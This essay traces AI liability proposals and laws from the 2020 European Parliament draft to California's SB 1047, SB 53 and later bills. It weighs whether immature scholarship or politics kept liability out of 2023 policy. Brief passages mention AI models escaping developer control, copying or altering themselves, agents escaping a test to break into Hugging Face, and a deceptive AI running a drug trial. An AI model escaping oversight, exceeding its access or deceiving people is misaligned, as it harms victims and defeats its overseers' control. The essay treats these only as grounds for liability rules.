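Four years later, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the Commission to propose a regulation and included a full draft. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to hold liability insurance. They could not escape liability by showing that the system had acted autonomously, but they would not be liable if the cause was *force majeure*, an extraordinary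 event outside their control.

The drafters compared an operator to the owner of a car, which fits a delivery robot better than a frontier model. A company that built a system and was its only operator would fall under the regulation. If a customer operated the system, its developer might instead fall under the older rules on defective products, which did not clearly cover software. Members of the Parliament described the highly autonomous systems they had in mind as "currently still very rare".

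Under the draft's €2 million cap, the families of 500 people killed in one accident would receive €4,000 each on average. The preamble justifies a low ceiling by saying that the regulation dealt with harm to a single person. For larger events, it encourages member states to set up temporary compensation funds. So the European Parliament had noticed the problem of very large losses but left it to national governments.

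A legislator who wanted to cover catastrophes could have kept the clause on strict liability and changed the cap. The insurance clause would have been harder to adapt, because it required cover in proportion to the capped amounts. A cap of €20 billion would have required operators to buy more insurance than Weil thought anyone sold, and if there were no cap, the clause would not have specified an amount. The Parliament had written a usable clause on strict liability, but nobody had worked out how much insurance against a catastrophe to require.

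Other scholars looked for ways to pay victims when the law could not identify a responsible party. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) suggested a fund for this purpose.

### The proposals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, published a paper on AI liability on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Three weeks later it published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief on what governments should do during such a pause.

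Liability was the fourth of the brief's seven recommendations and took up about a page. Developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI for critical functions, would be strictly liable for harm to "individuals, property, communities, and society". If a developer had authorised another company to deploy its system, victims could collect the full sum from either. This is a rough outline. The same page includes a financial penalty for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. A lawyer drafting a bill would have had to ask which rule the institute wanted, what counts as harm to society, and who could sue over it. The recommendation did not include insurance.

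In the same month Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, published 12 tentative ideas for American policy. One was to clarify developers' liability for concrete harms, particularly physical and financial ones, including those caused by careless security. Muehlhauser added that a new liability framework should address frontier models that carry out actions, but did not choose between negligence and strict liability, so the idea was closer to a slogan than a detailed proposal. Scherer had thanked Muehlhauser for comments on a draft of the 2016 article, which suggests that at least one prominent person concerned about AI catastrophe had known of a liability scheme for years.

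Hanson's *Foom Liability* was the only proposal of 2023 to combine strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages for near misses. But Hanson left the two main numbers in the formula open, expecting people to argue about them after accepting the idea, and did not say how much insurance a company should hold. A blogger who replied to Hanson suggested cover for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage for the most ambitious laboratories, but admitted that the figures felt arbitrary. The blogger also thought it would be hard to write a rule that separated dangerous software from harmless software.

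### What Arnold told the Senate

The Senate received a fuller plan at its closed forum on privacy and liability on 8 November. Mackenzie Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, made 12 recommendations on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI. Other participants opposed new liability. Arnold wanted Congress to impose strict liability in two situations and to consider it in a third:

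- **Weapons and infrastructure:** Developers, and some of the companies that deploy their models, would be strictly liable for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Models acting on their own:** Strict liability would apply if a model did harm by copying itself out of its developer's control, altering itself, spreading or pursuing its own goals.
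- **Stolen and published models:** Congress should consider strict liability when criminals misuse a model that they have stolen or whose weights the developer has published. Alternatively, it could create a duty to keep weights secure.

Arnold argued for the first rule because courts might treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Victims could then sue only the criminal, who probably could not pay. Congress had already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. The first rule would have covered the imagined attack on a hospital network if the network counted as critical infrastructure.

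The rule on autonomous models was meant to bar the defence that "the model did it". It would probably have applied to the AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could then have sought compensation for its losses without arguing about what a careful company would have done.

Arnold saw a problem with the third rule. If developers were liable for stolen weights but not for published ones, they could avoid liability by publishing. If they were liable for both, fewer would publish, and smaller firms and researchers would lose access to models they build on. Arnold suggested that Congress limit the rule to the largest developers, or protect developers that applied for a safe harbor, an exemption for companies that meet set conditions.

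Other recommendations dealt with problems that victims of ordinary AI accidents would also face. Congress should declare AI systems to be products and let victims collect full damages from any responsible company. It should limit contracts in which a powerful developer makes a smaller customer bear the cost of lawsuits. It should also state that Section 230 does not protect generative AI, and put a savings clause in any federal AI law so that people could still sue under state law.

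The statement contains no proposal for compulsory insurance or punitive damages. Arnold worried about criminals and small companies that could not pay, but not about a developer whose model did more harm than the developer was worth. For harm that nobody could remedy afterwards, such as an uncontrolled model or the collapse of a complex financial system, Arnold recommended stronger safety duties in advance. This was a considered answer to uninsurable harm, but it relied on regulation.

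Busy senators might have missed part of this, because the summary accompanying the website version of Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, mentions strict liability only for weapons and infrastructure. For models acting on their own, it recommends that the law hold a responsible person or company liable, which could also mean liability for negligence.

Arnold's statement was an outline, although much more precise than the April brief. Congressional staff would have had to define a developer, a deployer and an attack on critical infrastructure, and to decide how much a chatbot must contribute before its developer becomes liable, but they do such work routinely. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was about as unfinished, and in California Scott Wiener went from an outline in September 2023 to a full bill the following year. The statement's date is a stronger reason to doubt that it could have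 influenced the 2023 measures. President Biden had signed his executive order nine days earlier, and the Bletchley summit was over.

### A last attempt in Europe

EU legislators received a more specific proposal on 28 November. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) recommended adding strict liability for general-purpose AI to the proposed AI Liability Directive. The rule would cover systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, including Llama 2 and several other models already in use.

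Fernandez argued that negligence is a poor fit for general-purpose AI because judges have no accepted standard of care to apply. A judge who does not understand the technology in a patent case can ask an expert, but even experts may not know why a large model produced a particular output.

Fernandez also examined the contract terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection. All five disclaimed liability for most kinds of damages, and four limited what a customer could recover to $200 or less, or to the price paid. These terms mostly affect customers, since a contract does not normally bind someone who never signed it. But they could leave a small European company to pay for a defect in an American model.

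The paper specified which articles of the directive legislators should change and recommended forbidding financial ceilings on liability, which the Parliament's draft of 2020 had allowed. It left the wording of the new strict liability clause to legislators. Its recommendations for general-purpose AI did not include compulsory insurance, so a developer could still owe far more than it could pay.

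| Date | Proposal | Who would be strictly liable | What happens if the developer cannot pay | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Scherer | Companies behind uncertified AI | A fund, for certified AI only | Outline |
| October 2020 | European Parliament | Operators of high-risk AI | Compulsory insurance, up to a low cap | Text |
| April 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Developers of general-purpose AI and AI for critical functions | Nothing | Rough outline |
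| April 2023 | Muehlhauser | Not specified | Nothing | Slogan |
| 2023 | *Foom Liability* | Owners of AI systems, for certain harms | Compulsory insurance, sum not specified | Outline with a formula |
| 8 November 2023 | Arnold | Developers and some deployers, for certain harms | Nothing, but stronger safety duties in advance | Outline |
| 28 November 2023 | Fernandez | Developers of general-purpose AI | Nothing | Outline with suggested amendments |
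| January 2024 | Weil | Developers of advanced AI | Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses | Detailed outline with a formula |

### How new Weil's proposal was

Weil began work on the January 2024 paper during a fellowship in summer 2023 and made it public about six months later. The programme brought together 15 to 20 people, mostly from the social sciences and philosophy, and Weil was the only lawyer. Weil had known about AI risk for more than a decade but had thought of it as a technical problem, according to an interview with AXRP.

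In the same interview, in April 2024, Weil was "not aware of anyone proposing using tort law to deal with uninsurable risks before". The remark was probably about risks other than AI, since Filan had asked whether similar changes could apply to other catastrophic risks, and Weil answered with examples from nuclear power and biological laboratories. It doesn't show that the scholarship did not exist in 2023, because Weil's own paper cites Hanson's post, which proposed using tort law to deal with uninsurable risks from AI.

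The remark is more convincing as a description of legal scholarship. Polinsky and Shavell had explained how extra damages could make up for the chance of escaping liability, and Shavell had suggested compulsory insurance for injurers who could not pay. Hanson combined similar ideas in a blog post. Weil seems to have been the first legal scholar to develop them into a theory of damages for uninsurable AI risk and to examine how American law would have to change.

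Even then the proposal was unfinished. Weil said governments could not fully implement it until someone found out how much risk insurers could cover. The paper had assumed $1 trillion, while existing policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion. If a system might cause $100 billion in harm, the higher limit would require its developer to insure against the whole loss, while under the lower limit a court would count the loss as uninsurable and use it to calculate punitive damages after a near miss. Weil thought governments could begin with a rough version, and hoped to have the idea "fleshed out and ready to go" when they became willing to act.

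January 2024 was therefore less of a turning point than it appears. Weil's paper made a much better argument than anything from 2023, but it included no statutory text. If legislators could not use Arnold's outline because it was unfinished, they could not immediately use Weil's paper either.

### The compute threshold

The other claim in the explanation is that hurried governments adopt only what somebody has already worked out. The executive order of October 2023 is a counterexample. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold with little research behind it and no explanation in the order.

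Nobody had agreed on such a number. Within about six weeks of the order, Fernandez proposed 10^23 operations as the threshold for strict liability, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 as the point at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. These thresholds had different purposes, but the order's was a thousand times higher than Fernandez's, which suggests that none of them was determined by the science.

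In April, Muehlhauser listed 12 ideas, including compute thresholds and developer liability. To Muehlhauser's knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the 12 in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately, though experts had begun to draft details for most of them. Six months later, an executive order included a version of compute thresholds but not developer liability.

Monitoring compute did have more technical work behind it than liability. In April the Future of Life Institute cited a detailed design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for limiting how and when companies train AI systems, and a plan for government monitoring that Anthropic staff had contributed to. For its liability recommendation, the institute cited a magazine article about ChatGPT's plug-ins and OpenAI's description of GPT-4's risks. The United States already controlled exports of advanced chips. Officials interested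 in compute therefore had designs to borrow, though the exact threshold was largely a guess.

A wrong guess would also have done little harm. The order applied the 10^26 threshold only until the Commerce Department chose a better one. No publicly known model had passed it at the time, so most companies had nothing to report at first. If the threshold was ten times too low, officials would receive some unnecessary reports, whereas a similar mistake by a jury applying Weil's formula could cost a developer tens of billions of dollars.

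Hurried governments seem willing to accept an unfinished idea if mistakes would do little harm and officials could correct them later. A modest liability measure could have met that condition. For example, the order might have asked companies above the threshold to report how much liability insurance they held, which would have shown how far their coverage fell short of the harm they could do. The proposals of 2023 concentrated on full liability rules and did not suggest small first steps like this, so their authors share some of the responsibility for liability's absence from that year's policy measures.

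Officials could also have commissioned the missing research. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult experts and the public about models with published weights, because their risks and benefits were unclear. It did not call for a similar study of liability. If President Biden's advisers had wanted a liability rule and lacked only the details, a study would have been an obvious first step.

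### How much immaturity can explain

An earlier proposal could have changed only some of the measures. Even if Weil had published in January 2023, the executive order, the July commitments, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration could not have created a binding liability rule. At most, a good proposal might have led someone to ask that companies pledge in the voluntary documents to buy more insurance.

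The British white paper fits the explanation better, since ministers put off a decision on liability and asked the public for evidence. More research might equally have eased or confirmed their worry about innovation.

European officials had less reason to blame a lack of proposals. Fernandez says that the Parliament, an expert group advising the Commission, and the Commission's own public consultation had all favoured strict liability for some AI systems before the Commission chose fault-based rules. Immature scholarship could explain why nobody had adapted the Parliament's draft to frontier models, but not why the Commission proposed weaker rules even for ordinary accidents.

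The explanation also works better for some kinds of liability than for others. It is convincing for punitive damages for near misses, an idea found mainly in Hanson's short post before Weil. It is fairly convincing for compulsory insurance. Legislators could have copied the duty to insure from car insurance law or the Parliament's draft, but they had no good way to decide how much cover to require. It is weak for strict liability, which courts had applied to dynamite and wild animals for generations. The Parliament had drafted a version for AI, and in November 2023 Arnold told senators which catastrophic harms it should cover.

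Even where the scholarship was immature, that may not have been the underlying reason liability was left out. Weil had known about both AI risk and tort law for years and needed only about six months to combine them. The problem was difficult, but the delay seems to have been mainly because almost no legal scholars were working on it. Some had probably never thought of it, as Weil hadn't until he began this work. Others may have doubted that any legislature would listen.

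## Whether liability was politically unsuitable

Scholars may have neglected AI liability partly because they expected legislators to reject it. There are four possible reasons why it might have been unsuitable in 2023:

- Executive orders, voluntary pledges and summit declarations could not create a right to sue.
- Legislatures rarely make it easier to sue anyone.
- Companies and investors opposed liability.
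- Many people who wanted governments to act on catastrophic risk preferred prevention.

Only the claims about legislatures and companies are strictly political. The limits of an executive order are a matter of legal powers, and the comparison between prevention and liability concerns which policy works better. A change of government or public mood could remove a political obstacle, but it would not improve a bad policy.

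### What orders and pledges could do

Congress can change state tort law by statute because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice Liability Reform* (2003). President Biden had no such power. The companies that signed the July commitments could have promised to compensate victims, but nobody could have enforced a promise made in a voluntary pledge.

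Government documents can still affect lawsuits indirectly. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court may treat a company's breach of a binding safety rule as automatically negligent. Weil told AXRP that breaking guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would only be evidence of negligence. Executive Order 14110 directed the institute to write guidelines on AI safety, so the order could have helped some future claimants even though it gave them no new right.

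A summit could also have started work on liability across borders. If a model trained in one country caused a disaster in another, the victims might win in their own courts but be unable to collect damages. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce foreign tort judgments, but thinks it may not be feasible. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no commitment to enforce such judgments.

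The limits of these documents explain why they contain no right to sue, but not why governments relied on them. Legislatures had the power to change liability law in 2023, and some used it. The EU agreed on its product liability rules in December, and several American states amended their tort law. The remaining question is why no legislature did the same for frontier AI.

### The record of tort reform

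Weil told Filan that legislatures "almost never" pass reforms that make liability easier. Weil made an exception for some statutes, such as those on wrongful death, but said that tort reform nearly always limits liability.

The most detailed data come from the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns for such limits and offers legislators model bills. ATRA's *Tort Reform Record* (2023) lists the restrictions that states have enacted since 1986. *The Effects of Tort Reform* (Elliott 2004), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, used an earlier edition. The table compares the number of states in the two publications.

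| What the states restricted | By the end of 2003 | By July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything from one of several defendants | 38 | 40 |
| Punitive damages | 34 | 32 |
| The rule that ignores payments a victim has received from other sources, such as insurance | 25 | 24 |
| Damages for noneconomic harm, such as pain and suffering | 23 | 24 |

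Elliott's figures count states even if a court later struck down their only relevant law, so small differences between the columns mean little. Most of the states that restricted liability had done so by the end of 2003. Some later went further, such as Georgia and Florida, which had already limited joint and several liability and abolished it in 2005 and 2006 respectively.

These laws would reduce what the victims of an AI catastrophe could recover. Suppose a start-up adapts a frontier model to run a chemical plant, and an accident causes $10 billion of harm. A jury finds the start-up 90% responsible and the model's developer 10% responsible, but the start-up is worth only $100 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full $10 billion from the developer, if it had the money. In a state that makes each defendant pay only its own share, they would get $1 billion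 from the developer and $100 million from the start-up. ATRA objects to the older rule because a company with 5% of the responsibility can end up paying for everything.

Limits on punitive damages would be an even greater obstacle to Weil's proposal. According to Elliott, some states cap them at two or three times compensatory damages, and others at fixed sums of between $250,000 and $10 million. In Weil's example of the drug trial run by a deceptive AI system, 100 participants each lose $100,000 and receive $20 million in punitive damages. A cap of three times the loss would limit each award to $300,000. Legislators in a state with a cap would have to repeal or amend it before adopting the formula.

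The history of these restrictions is also discouraging for compulsory insurance. Many states passed their first ones in the mid-1980s, after liability insurance became expensive. The price of some commercial policies tripled between 1984 and 1986. A law requiring developers to buy insurance that hardly anyone sells could likewise lead to demands to limit liability.

2023 was an unusually good year for expanding liability. Legislators in at least eleven states introduced bills to widen liability for wrongful death, and five states enacted them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2023). Maine raised its limit on damages for the loss of a relative's companionship from $750,000 to $1 million, and its limit on punitive damages from $250,000 to $500,000. If a careless developer's model killed 1,000 people there, those two changes could increase the damages by as much as $500 million.

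Illinois began to allow punitive damages for wrongful death in August, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Illinois Wrongful Death Plaintiffs Can Now Recover Punitive Damages* explains. Minnesota let families claim for the pain a relative suffered before dying, according to Goldberg Segalla's *A Review of 2023 Efforts to Broaden Wrongful Death Acts*. New York's legislature passed two versions of a bill to widen wrongful death claims, but the governor vetoed one in January and the other in December.

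Only two states, Florida and Montana, enacted significant pro-business tort laws in 2023, according to *Behrens*, a notice from the law firm Shook. A paper for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, found that some populist Republicans supported the expansions of liability.

It is therefore hard to say how rare expansions are. ATRA counts only the reforms it supports, while the lawyers who reported the expansions mostly defend companies and were warning their clients about a trend. Still, "almost never" seems too strong, even for 2023 alone. Weil's point is more plausible for the kind of change that AI proposals required. The wrongful death laws increased what families could recover under existing claims or let more relatives sue, but they did not make a new industry strictly liable or require it to buy insurance.

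Weil gave two reasons for being more hopeful than the record suggests. First, judges are more even-handed than legislators, and have sometimes created new forms of liability, such as making manufacturers pay according to their market share when nobody can tell whose product caused an injury. Second, liability is a moderate alternative if legislators are considering a ban or a pause on training powerful models. Campaigners demanded a pause in 2023, but few legislators took up the idea, so liability had little chance to look moderate by comparison.

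### Who opposed liability

Arnold recommended strict liability at the Senate's closed forum on 8 November 2023, but other participants wanted developers to have less liability. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”*, Daniel Castro, speaking for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, agreed that liability gives businesses a reason to make safer products. But he wanted it to fall on operators, the companies that deploy AI systems, rather than on developers. The same language model might run a shop's customer service and a hospital's advice line, and its developer cannot foresee the risks of every use.

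Castro also asked Congress to extend Section 230 to answers that an AI system generates from other people's information. Otherwise, a search engine that used AI to summarise its results might face libel suits from which an ordinary search engine is protected.

The argument about operators makes sense for a customer service chatbot that gives wrong advice. It gives developers less protection from claims over a catastrophe, because the largest ones also operate their own chatbots. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so it would remain liable as an operator if its negligence helped criminals attack a hospital network. But if a developer published a model's weights and criminals ran it on their own computers, the criminals would be the only operators, and the victims would have nobody worth suing.

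In *Statement of Stu Ingis, Chairman of Venable LLP*, Ingis (2023) drew on three decades of organising business coalitions on data use. Ingis told senators that liability should not have "a chilling effect on AI and innovation", but gave no example or estimate of such an effect. Ingis preferred self-regulation, and praised the executive order, the G7 code and the Bletchley agreement for their focus on managing risk. None of these measures makes developers liable, and Ingis wanted any American framework to take a similar approach.

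Ingis and Castro spoke after governments had published all three documents, so their statements cannot have influenced the documents. The statements show what some business groups wanted, but not whether officials listened.

Weil offers more direct evidence of the technology lobby's influence. By April 2024 Weil was discussing parts of the liability proposal with state legislators, and said that many of them were afraid of upsetting the lobby or at least wanted to neutralise it. Weil also said that in a lot of states a bill is in trouble if all the technology companies oppose it. This is one person's account of reactions to an unusually demanding proposal, and it dates from the year after the 2023 measures. Weil thought the companies' hostility also helped to answer the accusation that AI safety campaigners are working to protect large companies from competition.

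The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups, later set out its own position in more detail. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* is an investor's case for rules that would suit its investments, and includes these recommendations:

- Courts would presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly responsible.
- Legislators would consider capping damages and setting a deadline, counted from a product's release, after which nobody could sue.
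- Each defendant would pay only its own share of the damages.
- Public officials, rather than private claimants, would bring cases about the development of AI.

If courts applied these rules to the attack on the hospital network, they would presume that the criminals, whom nobody can find, were liable. To hold the developer liable, the families would need to show that it was clearly responsible, for example because it had designed the chatbot for wrongdoing.

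The firm's main argument is that start-ups cannot afford long lawsuits, so heavy liability would leave the market to a few large companies. This is a serious objection to broad liability for everyone who builds AI tools, but it is much weaker against rules like Trout's, which would cover only a few major developers and only catastrophic harm.

Even so, a16z does not want to abolish liability. It would rather punish people who use AI to do harm than regulate how companies develop it, and so presents lawsuits and prosecutions as an alternative to safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes relief from liability as a way to encourage safety. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies and, in return, receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.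 The offer would attract developers only if they saw such claims as a significant cost.

Opponents of liability did not get all they wanted in 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley, from opposite parties, backed a right to sue AI companies, and Congress did not extend Section 230 as Castro had asked. Congress passed no major law on frontier AI that year, either to expand liability or to restrict it. General deadlock explains this at least as well as successful lobbying does.

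Liability also has organised supporters, chiefly the lawyers who represent injured people. According to another Federalist Society paper, they blocked pro-business bills in 2024 in states including Florida, Georgia and Missouri, with the help of some Republicans. But their priority was wrongful death. Lawyers who take a share of their clients' damages have more to gain from larger awards in today's fatal accidents than from a rule about a disaster that may never happen. The future victims of an AI catastrophe cannot lobby for themselves, because they do not know who they are. Even modest opposition from companies might therefore have kept liability for catastrophes off the agenda.

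### Whether prevention was the better choice

People who worried about AI catastrophes mostly had other priorities. Filan told Weil that most work on AI governance follows a plan in which scientists or officials find out how dangerous AI systems are and regulators then set rules for developers. Liability was only one of the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations in April 2023, and one of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas.

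One way to judge whether this preference was sound is to apply Shavell's four considerations: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost.

Frontier companies know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability. But no company can estimate the risk precisely, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this creates a version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would earn its developer $500 million and do an expected $1 billion of harm, for which the developer would have to pay. Five companies estimate the harm at $300 million, $700 million, $1 billion, $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion. Their estimates are right on average, but the company with the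 lowest estimate expects to profit and releases its model.

A regulator could stop an optimistic company from taking too few precautions by requiring every company to take the same ones, whatever it thought of the risk. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because the optimistic company would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. That works only if the insurer estimates the risk better than the company does, and insurers competing for the business could also underestimate it.

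Developers' limited ability to pay clearly favours regulation over liability. A safety rule can bind a company that could never pay for a catastrophe, provided that the regulator can check compliance and stop a release. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harm because they consider full liability unfair or undesirable, so victims might not recover all their losses even from a company that could afford to pay.

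The likelihood of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. When a thief steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. A power grid collapse would be obvious, and thousands of people would look for someone to sue. A pandemic would be just as obvious, but investigators might never find out whether its creators had used a chatbot. Liability would therefore deter some catastrophes better than others, even if developers could pay any damages.

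Administrative costs do not clearly favour either system. Regulation costs money every year, whereas most of the cost of liability arises only after an accident. If lawsuits cost a dollar for every dollar victims receive, as some estimates suggest, paying victims $10 billion would cost another $10 billion. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, the expected cost of the lawsuits would be $100 million a year. Regulation would be cheaper if the agency and the companies together spent less than that on enforcement and compliance, which is possible when there are only a few frontier developers to supervise.

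Shavell concluded that societies choose between liability and regulation fairly sensibly. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability, and heavily regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. AI development that risks catastrophe looks more like the second kind of activity, mainly because developers could not pay for the harm. Officials who put safety rules first in 2023 therefore had a good argument on the merits.

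The argument for leaving liability out altogether was much weaker. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Regulators do not know enough to set the right rule for every company, while liability deters too little when companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For example, if a regulator required ten safety tests of every developer, a developer that knew its model had an unusual weakness would have no legal reason to run an eleventh unless it could also be held liable for the harm.

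The preference for prevention also doesn't explain well why some of the 2023 measures left out liability. The EU imposed safety duties on developers. But the July commitments and the G7 code were voluntary, and Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of their safety tests, not to pass them. If governments had left out liability because they were sure that regulation was better, they would presumably have regulated more.

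### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Legal scholars debated the place of tort law more directly in 2024. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and support regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. In August, Weil replied that liability should be the main approach and that regulation should cover what liability cannot.

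Van der Merwe and colleagues see several advantages in tort law. Courts can judge each case after the harm has occurred, so nobody has to update a rulebook every time the technology changes. Companies would find it harder to win over courts in many states than a single agency. Liability also gives companies a reason to obey safety rules and sometimes to do more than they require.

But a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most cases settle before a court can clarify the law. Judges and juries may not understand the technology, and the experts who advise them often have close ties to the companies. Some harms, such as damage to an election, do not fit into a tort claim.

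Weil accepts that courts may be too slow and therefore wants legislators to set the rules in advance. This answers the objection about speed but gives up one of tort law's political advantages, because the liability rules would have to pass the same legislatures as regulation, where companies can lobby against them.

The main disagreement is about whether regulators could write good rules. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so regulators can require only precautions that people already understand. Companies that expected to pay for the harm would probably take those precautions anyway, and strict liability would also give them a reason to look for better ones. Weil considers nuclear power different because engineers know how to make reactors safe and officials can turn that knowledge into rules.

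This is a strong argument against relying only on detailed technical standards, but it is less persuasive against other kinds of regulation. Officials do not need to know how to build a safe model to make companies protect their models' weights from theft, report dangerous incidents or let outsiders test the models. They could also require a company to delay a release when tests reveal a danger that nobody knows how to remove.

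Weil also names some risks that liability would not control. A company may be unable to defend itself against hackers working for a foreign government, however much it would owe if they succeeded. Private liability would also be much less effective if governments nationalised AI development.

In another of Weil's hypothetical examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to their progress by releasing a system too early. If that system causes a disaster, victims could sue OpenAI but not Meta, because the link between Meta's decision and the harm is too indirect. Weil thinks this may justify regulating the publication of models directly.

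Van der Merwe and colleagues would put prevention first, but they want legislators to consider changing tort law at the same time as regulating. A statute could specify what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, or impose strict liability for certain risks. They are wary of laws that would protect companies from lawsuits in return for following safety rules, because protected companies would have less reason to do more than the rules require. They strongly oppose a general immunity like Section 230's.

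## What the bills of 2024 to 2026 show about the two explanations

Legislators began to vote on bills about catastrophic AI harm while scholars argued about the role of tort law. From January 2024, anyone drafting such a bill could borrow from Weil's and Trout's proposals.

### What each explanation predicts

If the state of the scholarship was the obstacle, we would expect legislators to have begun adopting liability once the proposals existed. They would have started with strict liability, which was the best understood, then moved on to compulsory insurance and finally to punitive damages for near misses. Opponents of the bills that failed would have objected to vague definitions or unworkable calculations, and drafts that fixed these problems would have done better.

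If politics was the obstacle, better drafting should have made little difference. Legislators would weaken liability bills, governors would veto them, and companies would find sponsors for bills giving them immunity. Liability would advance only when the politics changed, for example after a frightening incident.

Slow progress fits both explanations, because even popular bills often take several years to pass. The most informative cases are those where legislators could draw on the same scholarship but treated liability differently.

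The table lists the main American bills, drafts and laws. Congress had enacted none of the federal ones by early December 2026.

| Measure | Liability rule | Does it reach catastrophic harm? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Reasonable care, enforced by the attorney general | Yes, that was its purpose | Passed, then vetoed |
| Rhode Island bill, 2025 | Close to strict, for harm to people not using the model | Yes, at any scale | Did not pass in 2025 |
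| Lummis's RISE Act, June 2025 | Immunity when professionals use AI | Rarely | Not enacted |
| California SB 53, 2025 | No new liability for harm | Yes, through reporting duties | Law |
| California AB 316, 2025 | Removes one defence | In principle | Law |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Federal products liability | In principle | Not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | In principle | Not enacted |
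| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Immunity unless the developer was reckless or meant the harm | It covers nothing else | Legislators passed a different frontier AI bill |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026, and FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new liability for harm | Yes, through audits and reporting | Not enacted |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, July 2026 | Strict | It covers nothing else | A template for states |
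| Hawley–Murphy bill, autumn 2026 | Liability for reckless design | If an AI agent's hacking causes it | Not enacted |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act, October 2026 | Strict | In principle | Draft |

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also need a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down.

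This was a negligence rule, and the bill gave victims no new right to sue. The state's attorney general could seek damages, as well as civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing would risk a first penalty of at most $20 million, which is small compared with $500 million of harm. The bill didn't require insurance.

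Legislators weakened California's SB 1047 before passing it. Amendments in August 2024 replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. They also barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties for most breaches that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

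Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether companies used the models in high-risk settings. In his veto message, he also called for rules with a better empirical basis. That complaint is about the immaturity of the science of AI risk, so a better theory of damages would not have answered it.

Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose 2025 draft report suggested that insurance could be useful. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the group that insurance would probably not work without liability, since companies have little reason to insure against damages they will never owe. The group received this advice, from two of the scholars who had worked most on the subject, more than five months before California enacted its next frontier AI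 law.

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It adds no liability for catastrophic harm and doesn't require insurance. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a model caused 1,000 deaths, the victims' families would still have to sue under existing tort law, though the published plan might help them show that the developer had broken its own safety rules.

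SB 53 is some evidence against the claim that legislators were waiting for a workable text. Both houses had approved statutory language for a duty of reasonable care in 2024, yet legislators left it out of SB 53. But they also left out the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits, so liability was one of several provisions dropped in a general shift to transparency requirements.

Two weeks later Newsom signed two laws that did help people sue. AB 316 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Arnold had asked Congress in 2023 to rule out much the same defence. Companies can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law is much weaker than strict liability.

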